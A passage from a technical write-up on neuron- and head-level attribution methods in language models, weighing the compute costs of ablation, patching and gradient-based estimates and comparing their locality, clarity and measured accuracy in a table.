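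The shift in step 4 may need more exact measurements. Zhang and colleagues used 256 per layer. Doing this in all 28 layers would take 7,168 measurements per prompt and 716,800 in total, about 3% of the number that exhaustive measurement would need. A single pilot for the whole model would take far fewer, but their experiments do not show whether the layers' errors are similar enough for one correction to work for all of them.

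The random test can give a lot of information about typical units but very little about rare ones. If none of the 6,400 random measurements shows an effect above a chosen size, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 2,100 of the untested cases exceed it. There could still be over 100 important neurons per prompt. Patching random subsets, as Kramár and colleagues do, is a better use of the same runs for ruling out a single large effect that the measure being tested missed.

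If the scores of single neurons do not reproduce, neurons can be ablated in groups of 100 instead. The model has 2,509 such groups, so ablating each one on all 100 prompts takes about 251,000 runs, or 1% of the number needed to ablate neurons one by one. This measures each group's effect exactly, but does not show which neurons in the group are responsible.

### How the families compare

In the table, n is the number of units, and passes are counted for one prompt unless stated otherwise. The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so they are not a basis for ranking the families. "Top-five error" refers to Zhang and Wang's tests on attention heads.

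| Family | Passes | Locality | Clarity | Well-posedness | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation of single units | n | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a fixed replacement value and effects above the rounding error | The reference |
| Activation, selectivity, information | 1, over many prompts | Mostly no | No | Depends on the dataset and categories | Correlation of 0.07 for raw activation |
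| Attribution patching | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for smooth networks | Median error of 4–7% for heads and for neurons after the activation function; top-five error of 7–69% |
| Attribution patching with softmax repair | 3, plus less than 2 forward passes' worth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finds more of the important queries and keys |
| Integration over one unit | About 20n | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough points | Top-five error of 3–64% |
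| Integration along a shared path | 10–20 | No | Partly | Depends on the path | Correlation of 0.79 for conductance |
| Curvature correction of one unit | 3n | Yes | Yes | Yes, for smooth networks | Top-five error of 1–66% |
| RelP | 3 | Partly, because it freezes some responses | Partly | Depends on the rules | Correlation of 0.55–0.99 for whole layers; unknown for single neurons |
| GIM | 3 | Partly | No | Depends on the temperature | Top-five error of 21–90% |
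| Gradient directions in the weights | 2 per paraphrase | No | No | Depends on the paraphrases | Top ten heads all in the known IOI circuit |
| Guided-AP | 3, plus 256 per layer | Only for measured units | Yes | Varies with the pilot | Total error of 0.6–1.3% of the total effect |
| Random groups (COAR) | About n or more | No | Partly, as an average over other ablations | Depends on the ablation rate | Correlation of 0.65–0.85 with joint ablations |
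| Shapley values | Many times n | No | Partly | Depends on the set of units | Good at choosing groups to remove; single effects untested |
| Learned causal importance | Separate training for each model | No | No sign or size of effect | No, if units are interchangeable | Fails under adversarial ablation |
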